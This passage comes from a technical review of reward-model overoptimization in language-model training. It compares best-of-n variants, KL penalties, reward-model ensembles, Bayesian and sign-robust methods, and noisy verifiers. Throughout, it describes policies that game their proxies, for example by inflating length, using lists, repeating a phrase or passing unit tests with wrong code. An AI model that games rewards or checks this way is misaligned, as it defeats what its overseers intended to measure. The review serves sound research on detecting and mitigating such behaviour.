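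Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and constructed a true reward that matched the proxy except among the highest-scoring answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the two diverged only in the top 5 percent of answers, tuned soft selection achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, then selected from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where true reward rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n, tuned soft selection kept it at its peak.

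Stopping at the right point would achieve the same result. Soft selection looks better at large n because ordinary best-of-n is past its peak, but anyone with the true scores that HedgeTune needs could use them to choose n instead. In the earlier Gaussian example with a curved true reward, a well-chosen n did better than Gumbel noise could.

### Separating the number of samples from the caution

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that n has to do two jobs. A large n is necessary to find good answers, and a small n is necessary to avoid the reward model's worst errors. Their bound on regret, the shortfall against a better target policy, has a term for each:

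regret ≲ R_max × C × log(R_max/ε) / n + ε√n

R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε (the reward model's error) and C (how far the target policy is from the base policy) are the same as in Jain and colleagues' bound. As n increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Even with the best n, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method's shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.001 means a worst-case regret of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible method.

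Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate parameter β to control caution. It samples n answers and finds a cutoff c at which the average of max(0, (r − c)/β) is exactly 1. It then draws new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Suppose the base policy gives five answers with equal probability, scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. With β = 2 the cutoff is 2, and the answers scored 3, 4 and 9 are chosen 10, 20 and 70 percent of the time. Soft best-of-n over the same five answers with λ = 0.5 would choose the top one 85 percent of the time.

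The weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so an answer can become at most roughly R_max/β times as probable as it is under the base policy. Like quantilization, this limit protects against exploits that the base policy rarely produces. For a fixed β, the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large n.

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. As n grew, best-of-n's proxy score kept climbing, but its accuracy rose and then fell. With InferenceTimePessimism, the proxy score levelled off and accuracy did not decline, because β rather than n restricted the search. The ideal β is again ε/√C, which developers usually cannot calculate. Still, a cap on probability ratios has a better worst case than any choice of n, so by this measure it does more than stop the same search earlier.

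### Retrying until a test passes

Programmers often replace the reward model with unit tests. A model writes a program, runs the tests, and tries again if the program fails. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that some wrong programs pass the tests, and that these limit the method's accuracy at any compute budget.

Suppose correct programs always pass and wrong ones pass with probability ε. If each attempt is correct with probability a, a program that passes is correct with probability

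a / (a + (1 − a)ε)

The formula does not include the number of attempts. Retrying raises the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

Retrying can do harm when a set mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a = 0.8, half are hard, with a = 0.01, and ε is 0.05. A passing program is then correct 99 percent of the time on an easy problem but only 17 percent of the time on a hard one. Suppose also that a correct program earns 1 point, a wrong one that passes loses 1 point, and giving up scores 0.

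| Maximum attempts | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.16 |

The first few attempts solve nearly all the easy problems. After that, most new passes are wrong answers to hard problems. In experiments that also penalized false passes, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10.

They also found that models with lower accuracy on a single attempt had more false passes, so a weak model cannot catch up with a sufficiently strong one by retrying. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the link between accuracy and false passes on three coding benchmarks. In mathematics, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck answers that an automatic verifier had passed. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts needed, and language-model judges underestimated the problem.

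Writing more tests helps only if the new tests catch different errors. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model was given coding tasks based on a false premise, wrote the tests itself, and used them to choose among 64 programs. Adding tests reduced the rate of avoidable wrong choices by at most 0.4 points on one benchmark and about 3 points on another. The extra tests repeated the same misunderstanding, much as extra comparisons from biased raters repeat the bias.

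### KL penalties and early stopping

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a small n in best-of-n sampling is a short training run or a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping, at least with their training settings. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence, and a stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

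The researchers' algorithm, PPO, also discourages each update from moving too far from the most recent policy. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on distance from the base policy, but the researchers do not know why. Smaller updates might therefore do more than delay the decline, though the researchers did not test this separately.

Stopping early is worth more if developers then collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the gains sum to

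k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Four stages would give 2.4 times the gain of a single reward model, measured at the distance where the single model's gain would peak. This prediction comes from the fitted formula, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. The improvement would come from new information about the true objective, and the short stages limit how far each reward model has to extrapolate.

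Algorithms that have no separate reward model show the same rise and fall. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With weak KL penalties, performance was often best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then declined. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require repeated training on the same examples, the usual cause of overfitting.

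A KL penalty can also be too strong. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using a version of DPO in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and a language-model judge picks the better of each pair. A separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results on an Elo scale, like that used in chess. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The policies had moved less than about 1 nat by the researchers' smoothed estimate, and in that range a strong penalty mostly prevented useful learning.

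Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that a KL penalty helped a model on harmlessness but slightly hurt it on helpfulness. They compared Llama2-7B policies with a policy trained with their own reward model, again using GPT-4 as the judge. Without the penalty, the policy trained on an ordinary reward model lost 64 percent of harmlessness comparisons and won 8 percent. With the penalty, it lost 35 percent and won 28 percent. On helpfulness, the penalty raised its losses from 59 to 64 percent.

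Reward models can also benefit from shorter training. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training. It agreed with the gold judge on 79.2 percent of test pairs after 250 steps and 82.3 percent after 300, yet training against the 250-step version produced the better policy. This is a single comparison, but it shows that accuracy on a fixed set of stories can be a poor guide to when to stop training a judge.

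### Stopping without a gold score

All these experiments used a gold model or a trusted judge to find the peak. A developer with a perfect judge could train on its scores directly, so the practical problem is to find a cheaper or less accurate signal that can still show when to stop.

The split-data check that Lambert describes can show when a policy starts to exploit the random errors of one reward model. The law of Aouad and colleagues suggests a KL budget based on the number of comparisons, but the law includes a constant whose value is unknown for real data. For best-of-n, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a criterion that uses only reward scores to estimate the risk of oversampling. The underlying theory describes very large n, and the paper leaves open how to recognize the relevant patterns at realistic values of n.

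Miao and colleagues offer a more direct indicator for reinforcement learning, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability. It works as follows:

1. Train a reward model that turns each answer into a vector of numbers, adds random noise to the vector, and predicts preferences from the result. A penalty discourages the vector from carrying information that doesn't help to predict preferences.
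2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors for answers from the base policy.
3. For each new answer with vector s, compute the squared distance D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ), which counts a deviation as larger if base-policy answers rarely vary in that direction.
4. Flag the answer if fewer than 1 percent of base-policy answers should lie that far out. For a vector with two components, the cutoff is D² = 9.2.
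5. Report the share of flagged answers.

For an unchanged policy, the share should be about 1 percent if the vectors are roughly normally distributed. In training runs with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply under ordinary reward models. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay much further out than other answers. The researchers recommend using the indicator for early stopping and for choosing training settings.

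However, the indicator measures how unusual an answer is, so a policy that learned to solve problems the base policy always failed might also trigger it. The indicator can miss overoptimization too, which is more worrying. If the base policy already flatters users in a fifth of its answers, a policy that flatters them every time may produce no outliers.

The evidence for the indicator also depends on GPT-4's labels. The researchers asked GPT-4 to look for known problems such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition, so they could not confirm that the indicator detects other exploits. The indicator also requires their special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal vectors did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. It is a reasonable alarm for sudden, strange behaviour, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the true objective is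 still improving.

The special reward model puts noise inside the proxy. On familiar helpfulness comparisons, it was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model built on Llama2-7B (73.7 against 73.6 percent), but it was more accurate on the unfamiliar comparisons in the RewardBench benchmark (68.7 against 64.9 percent). The noise and the information penalty work together in this design, so these results can't show how much the noise contributed.

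### Larger and smaller policies

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. The gold scores of both policies peaked at nearly the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. The results were similar whether the proxy had 12 million or 3 billion parameters.

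The results suggest that optimization mostly reweights answers the base policy can already give. A larger model would then start from a better set of answers without searching harder for the proxy's errors. Over the same number of training steps, the larger policy moved less in KL divergence from its starting point.

Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models overoptimized more. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with three algorithms and seven strengths of KL penalty. Under the same penalties, the smallest model moved much further from its base policy and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The largest was less prone to it, and with one of the algorithms it showed little or none.

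To find out what the models had learned, they measured how well an answer's length alone predicted the change in its probability. Length explained a larger share of the change in the smallest model than in the larger two, and a larger share under a tight KL budget. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features of the data. If so, restricting the optimizer could strengthen a bias towards length. But a tightly limited policy changes little overall, so a larger share does not necessarily mean longer answers.

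The two studies restricted different things. In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, with an implied reward of

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

for answer y to prompt x, up to a constant for each prompt. A smaller policy is therefore also a smaller proxy. Gao and colleagues held the proxy fixed and changed only the policy, which is the better test of limited optimizer capacity. Their own results on reward model size suggest why Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model did so badly.

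Raychev and colleagues also kept the judge separate from the policy. They trained policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all using 4-billion-parameter judges. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

With the verdict-only judge, larger policies achieved higher gold ratings throughout the range, so limiting policy size would only have lowered performance. Across all the experiments with such judges, each doubling of policy size was associated with a gain of about 176 Elo points, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning about 73 percent of comparisons.

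With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked at about step 460, near the end of the run. The largest policy had the highest peak of the four, so a developer who could stop at the right time would still choose it. Using a smaller policy mainly delayed the decline, as in the half-speed run in the earlier example. Someone who looked only at the later steps could mistake this delay for resistance to overoptimization.

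An important weakness of these results is that the policies may have exploited the gold judge too. It agreed with readers' votes on 79 percent of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked its agreement with people on the stories the policies wrote. The gold judge was a verdict-only judge, and in one run with a judge of that type, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's best-rated point began with the same line. A different 235-billion-parameter model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training and picked those from the verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases. A rising gold rating is therefore only moderate evidence that larger policies wrote better stories.

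### Why small control networks behaved differently

Pan and colleagues trained their traffic networks from scratch, so a network's size affected whether it could learn to block the on-ramp. A pretrained language model of almost any size can already write a longer answer, agree with the user or repeat a phrase. Optimization only has to make these behaviours more frequent, so using a smaller policy gives little protection against them. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid tasks, even a 1.5-billion-parameter model quickly learned to step back and forth over a rewarded tile.

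The proxies also differed. The traffic proxy was a fixed formula with a specific loophole that an agent either found or missed, which explains the sudden change in behaviour. A learned reward model has many small errors that get worse as answers move away from its training data. The nearly identical peaks in Gao and colleagues' experiment suggest that how far a policy has moved can then matter more than its number of parameters.

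The comparisons also cover very different ranges of model size. Some of Pan and colleagues' largest networks were about 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The largest policy was 5 times the size of the smallest in Gao and colleagues' experiment, 7 times in Rafailov and colleagues' and 13 times in Raychev and colleagues'. A sudden change could occur outside those ranges, especially if an exploit requires skills that only much stronger models have. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

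## Penalizing disagreement among reward models

Adding noise to reward scores mostly weakens selection, but randomness can also help developers find which scores to doubt. Suppose a developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The seed sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The models will score familiar answers similarly because the data largely determine those scores. Scores for unfamiliar answers depend more on the seed, so they tend to differ more. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, can give a similar spread of scores from a single model.

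A disagreement penalty lowers an answer's score when the reward models' scores for it differ widely. Once the reward models are trained, the same answer always gets the same combined score, so the policy optimizes a new, fixed proxy. Picking a reward model at random for each answer would only make the policy optimize the average of their scores.

### Three ways to combine scores

If k reward models give an answer the scores R₁ to R_k, with average R̄, the common rules are:

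- Average: R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Minimum: the lowest of the Rᵢ
- Variance penalty: R̄ − λ × (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

Here are the results for three outputs and four reward models, with λ = 0.1.

| Output | Scores | Average | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 6.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.8 | 1.78 |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 | 4.00 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

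Suppose A is a good answer, B exploits an error in the first reward model, and C exploits an error that all four share. Averaging selects B over A and the other two rules select A over B, but all three rules select C if it is available.

The variance penalty ranks A above B only when λ exceeds about 0.053. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 makes the mean 10 times larger and the variance 100 times larger, so λ must be a tenth as large to have the same effect.

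Taking the minimum has a different weakness. Preference comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores fits the comparisons equally well. If one model's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum will usually be that model's score and the others will have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, counter this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred near zero.

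To see what the rules can and cannot correct, write each score as

Rᵢ = X + S + Eᵢ

where X is the true value, S is an error common to all the models and Eᵢ is an error specific to model i. If the individual errors are independent, averaging divides their variance by k. The spread among the scores depends only on the Eᵢ, so neither averaging nor a penalty removes S.

If the individual errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every answer, the measured spread is statistically independent of both the average score and the true value. Subtracting the spread then only adds noise to the selection. The penalty can improve on averaging only if individual errors are larger for some answers than for others, as they are for B.

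### Reward models that differ only by seed

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the three rules using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained five proxies with different seeds on the same 46,000 comparisons and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they repeated the experiment with 25 percent of the labels flipped.

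The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. At that maximum, combining five 44-million-parameter proxies gave a higher gold score than single proxies achieved on average, by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with flipped labels. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually declined when the proxies' scores were averaged, but not when the minimum or the variance penalty was used.

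These gains are measured at equal n, and therefore at equal KL. Part of the 75 percent gain comes from the decline of the single proxies, which a smaller n would have avoided. The 30 percent gain is better evidence that the whole curve is higher, because the researchers struggled to find any overoptimization with clean labels. The average score can also rise a lot while typical prompts improve only modestly. With flipped labels, the combined 44-million-parameter proxies chose the better answer on only about 58 percent of prompts.

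The table shows how often the final answers beat those from single reward models, with 25 percent of labels flipped.

| Proxy size | Best-of-n, average | Best-of-n, variance penalty | Reinforcement learning, average | Reinforcement learning, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging provides most of the benefit. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds another 7 to 8 points, probably because the policy can move towards answers that only one reward model scores too highly. With flipped labels, disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy optimized the average, but rose by only about 20 percent when it optimized the penalized score.

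Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced the decline during reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline with no notable loss of gold score, even in a run of 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered performance.

The minimum and variance rules matched or beat the average single reward model at every KL weight tested, so their benefit remains even with a tuned KL penalty, at least in final scores. A single-model run stopped at its peak would have scored closer to them.

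Penalizing disagreement requires training several reward models and running all of them on every answer. Four worked noticeably better than three, while a fifth added little. A developer could not instead use only the seed that did best on held-out data, because in one set of five, optimizing against the reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower losses did.

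Randomly flipped labels are a favourable test for ensembles because they push the reward models in no consistent direction, so much of the resulting error differs between models and averages out. But if human raters all like long answers, the models share the resulting error, and averaging does not remove it.

### Different pretraining helps more

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering helpfully in a dialogue. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare groups of five reward models that shared a pretraining seed with groups of five that did not.

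Within each size, the reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons but still made different choices. Given 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models from different pretraining runs chose the same one 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for two from the same run.

When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice scored on average 2.21 higher than a random summary by the model's own scoring. The gain was 1.96 when scored by other reward models from the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models from different pretraining. The measured overestimate is thus less than half as large when the scoring models share the same pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues note that, for this reason, the split-data experiment Lambert describes may have understated reward hacking.

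Combining differently pretrained models also gave better results. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the best-of-64 summary higher than one from the base policy, with scores combined by averaging.

| Size of each reward model | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
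| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The number of samples is the same throughout, so this is again an improvement at equal KL. But five models of 770 million parameters each, 3.85 billion in total, did no better than a single model of 3 billion. Five of the smallest models, 1.1 billion in total, did clearly worse than a single model of 770 million. On the helpfulness task, however, the five 770-million-parameter models did slightly better than the single 3-billion-parameter model, 79.2 against 77.9 percent. An ensemble is therefore not clearly better than a larger reward model that uses similar compute per scored answer. Separate pretraining runs also add a much larger amount of compute up front.

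The choice of rule mattered little. Averaging was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse. (Their version of the disagreement penalty deducts the standard deviation instead of the variance.)

In reinforcement learning, they trained policies roughly to convergence at several KL weights, so their results allow a comparison with a tuned penalty. The judge's scores on helpfulness with the 3-billion-parameter reward models were as follows.

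| KL weight | One reward model | Average of five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.65 |

The ensemble makes no difference under a strong KL penalty. When the penalty is weak, the ensemble's score keeps rising after the single model's has started to fall, and it reaches a higher peak. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also did better in plots of score against KL. On summarization, they raised the best score from 1.73 to 2.37, though ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds reached 2.36.

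The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2-Large, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to judge the largest models' results. Its judgments still favoured the ensembles, but showed more cases in which reinforcement learning made answers worse as KL grew.

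### Errors that every reward model shares

The policies trained against ensembles still developed obvious exploits. In the human comparison data for helpfulness, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the original post.

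The third task rewarded summaries of news articles for agreeing with their source. The policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded this, and ensembles improved the results only slightly.

These cases resemble output C. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. As optimization moves the policy away from that data, all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout has the same problem.

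Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more models. In the earlier Gaussian example, best-of-1,000 with one reward model improves true value by 2.29. If half of that model's error variance is shared, averaging five models raises the gain to 2.56, and no number of models can raise it above 2.65. Removing the shared error as well would allow a gain of up to 3.24.

### Cheaper ensembles

Several reward models can share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on a single 1.3-billion-parameter network and compared them with three full reward models. In reinforcement learning, both ensembles reached similar gold scores at a given KL, and both avoided much of the decline seen with a single reward model. The shared network needed one pass over the training data, while each full model got three.

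Other designs average the weights of several reward models or give each member its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights added to a common network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which adapters protected against reward hacking better than separate output layers. But members that share a network have the same pretraining and most of the same internal features, so judging by Eisenstein and colleagues' results, they will probably miss errors that separately pretrained models would reveal.

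### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model represents uncertainty with probability distributions inside one model instead of several trained copies. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe each answer by a list of non-negative factors θ and score it as

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

where the Φ values are non-negative weights common to all answers. Training draws both θ and Φ at random from learned distributions, and a penalty keeps these distributions close to a prior that favours using few factors. The aim is to stop the reward model from relying on many weak cues such as length. Uncertainty affects what the reward model learns, and the formula makes no separate deduction for it.

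In a best-of-n test, Duan and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on 40,000 comparisons and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. They increased n to 405, a KL of about 5 nats. With the newer of their two base models, the responses selected by an ordinary reward model had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. Those selected by the Bayesian model had the highest gold scores, and its proxy score stayed in line with the gold score as KL grew. This is an improvement at equal KL, and it adds little training time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model took 11.86 hours to train instead of 11.70.

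Evidence is mixed on whether penalizing disagreement removes biases that the reward models share. On a set of comparisons where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy on those comparisons rose only about 3 percentage points from 33.6 percent, so the model still scored the worse answer higher in most of them.

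Their reinforcement-learning experiments compare finished policies on benchmarks, so the results do not show whether the gain would remain with a tuned KL penalty. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the Bayesian reward model raised its average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 67.5 to 75.0 percent. (The paper lists 62.8 as the starting average, but its eight scores average 67.5.) Two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension, account for 7.0 of the 7.5 points. Two human experts who compared 50 pairs of answers preferred the trained model in 51 percent of their judgments and the original in 31 percent. That comparison shows that training helped, but it does not show that an ordinary reward model would have done worse.

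### Advantage sign robustness

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for doubtful scores using only one reward model. Their method, SignCert-PO, applies to algorithms that sample a group of answers to each prompt and calculate each answer's advantage A, which is its reward minus the group average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, so a reward error that flips the sign of A changes the answer's probability in the wrong direction.

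A typical reward model turns an answer into a vector h and computes its score as w·h + b, where w holds the weights of the last layer. If h̄ is the group's average vector, the advantage is A = w·(h − h̄). Changing w by δ changes A by δ·(h − h̄), which is at most ‖δ‖ × ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change in w that can bring A to zero, the point where its sign flips, therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

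SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. It sets ε so that a chosen share of the answers in each batch, such as 40 percent, have a Δ below ε, which reverses the sign of their advantages.

For a positive advantage, the adjusted value is A − ε‖h − h̄‖. This is the minimum rule applied to an imaginary ensemble of all last layers within a distance ε of w. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 2, and their vectors lie 1 and 4 units from the group average. With ε = 1, the adjusted advantages are 1 and −2, so training makes the more unusual answer less probable. For a negative advantage, ε‖h − h̄‖ is added instead of subtracted. An answer with an advantage of −2 at a distance of 4 is adjusted to +2, so training can reinforce a poorly rated answer because it is unusual.

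The adjustment changes training only because it assumes the worst case. Ono and colleagues show that if w follows a normal distribution centred on its trained value, the average advantage over that distribution is A. Averaging over this uncertainty would therefore reproduce ordinary training, as zero-mean noise on the reward does.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones.

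| Method | End of training | Best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 55.8% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.1% |

The two runs differ by 39 points at the end of training but by only about 6 at their peaks. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have provided most of the benefit. Slower optimization alone cannot explain the remaining 6 points, and SignCert-PO reached its higher gold reward at a much lower KL than the ordinary run had at its peak.

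When the researchers varied the KL weight for ordinary training, no run reached SignCert-PO's peak gold reward. Both methods collapsed when the KL penalty was very weak, so SignCert-PO still needs a sufficiently strong one. The researchers chose each method's settings by the gold win rate, which a developer would not have. SignCert-PO adds negligible computation, with each training step taking 7.47 seconds compared with 7.54 for ordinary training.

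SignCert-PO's advantage was smaller elsewhere. With 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, its final win rate on summaries was 91.2 percent, compared with 89.9 for ordinary training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter models, it scored 66.0 percent and ordinary training 66.9. The method helped most when preference data were scarce, which suggests that it mainly corrects random errors. All the last layers in the imaginary ensemble use the same vectors h, so an exploit that looks typical of its group and scores well under all these layers escapes the penalty.

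Ono and colleagues got much worse results with real ensembles than Coste and colleagues did. Three reward models with a disagreement penalty did worse than ordinary training in all four summarization settings, winning only 6.1 percent of comparisons with the 1-billion-parameter policy. The researchers had used smaller reward models in the ensemble to keep total size comparable, but three full-sized ones did no better (5.9 percent). On a second task, following general instructions, the ensemble beat ordinary training at both model sizes tested. The summarization failures may be partly due to using three reward models instead of five, but they show that a disagreement penalty does not reliably help.

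### Updating the reward model

Disagreement penalties leave the reward model fixed and are meant to keep the policy away from answers that the model scores unreliably. Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. In Ono and colleagues' summarization test, retraining the reward model every 100,000 samples raised the final win rate of ordinary training from 21.0 to 57.6 percent, nearly matching SignCert-PO. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3 percent.

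In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update part of the reward model after every training step and give it access to the policy's internal states. Their method raised the win rate on the same kind of summaries by 6.3 points with little overhead. However, it collects no new human judgments. Instead, it trains the reward model further on the answers that model scored highest and lowest in each group, treating them as the preferred and rejected examples. If the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, the update will teach the reward model to prefer it more strongly.

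## Training runs with random rewards or perturbed weights

Disagreement penalties use randomness to build a better proxy, which then stays fixed. A developer can also add randomness to the training run, by corrupting the rewards or perturbing the policy's weights. Most experiments with corrupted rewards test whether a policy can still learn from them. Far fewer test whether the corruption keeps the policy from exploiting its proxy.

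### Learning from a checker that makes random mistakes

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The program checks maths problems by comparing the final answer with an answer key, and code by running unit tests. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the group-based advantage described earlier (an answer's reward minus its group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

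Suppose a checker accepts a random share a of wrong answers and rejects a random share b of correct ones. Correct answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − a − b

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this gap affects GRPO. If p is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly, then

dp/dt = −η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

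where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Only J can change the sign. If it is positive, p falls towards zero, however slowly. At J = 0 the policy drifts, and below zero it gets worse. In Rad and colleagues' runs with the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, learning turned into unlearning at J = 0, as predicted.

Two checkers with the same J can do different amounts of damage. Suppose 85 percent of answers are wrong. The factor J/s is 2.80 for a perfect checker. At J = 0.3, it is 0.85 if the checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 60 percent of correct ones, but 0.63 if those rates are swapped. Wrong acceptances do more harm on hard tasks because most answers are wrong. The coding runs fit this pattern. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that accuracy at J = 0.3 was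 16.0 percent when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 percent when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 percent without noise.

Wrong rejections matter more near the end of training. Once most answers are correct, cutting the error rate tenfold takes about 3 times as many steps with a perfect checker, but 10 times as many with one that randomly rejects correct answers. In a run of fixed length, this delay looks like a lower final score.

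Gupta and Joshi also list results from other teams that reversed rewards at random.

| Rewards reversed | Model or task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark | 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise |
| For 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Training collapsed |
| For up to 15% of whole groups | Code with unit tests | Best reward within 2 points of the noise-free run |
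| For 10% of individual answers | Code with unit tests | 3.0 to 4.7 points lost |
| For individual answers, with a KL penalty and a fixed training length | Several models | 0.2 to 30.7 points lost |

Training often works despite a lot of noise, but not always. Reversing 30 percent of rewards leaves J at 0.4, which should only have slowed the Llama model's training.

In these experiments, random error is usually the checker's only flaw, so there is no exploit for the noise to prevent, and the results show how much the noise harms training. Other work tries to correct for the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the training signal for the checker's error rates and improved reasoning under both artificial and real checker noise.

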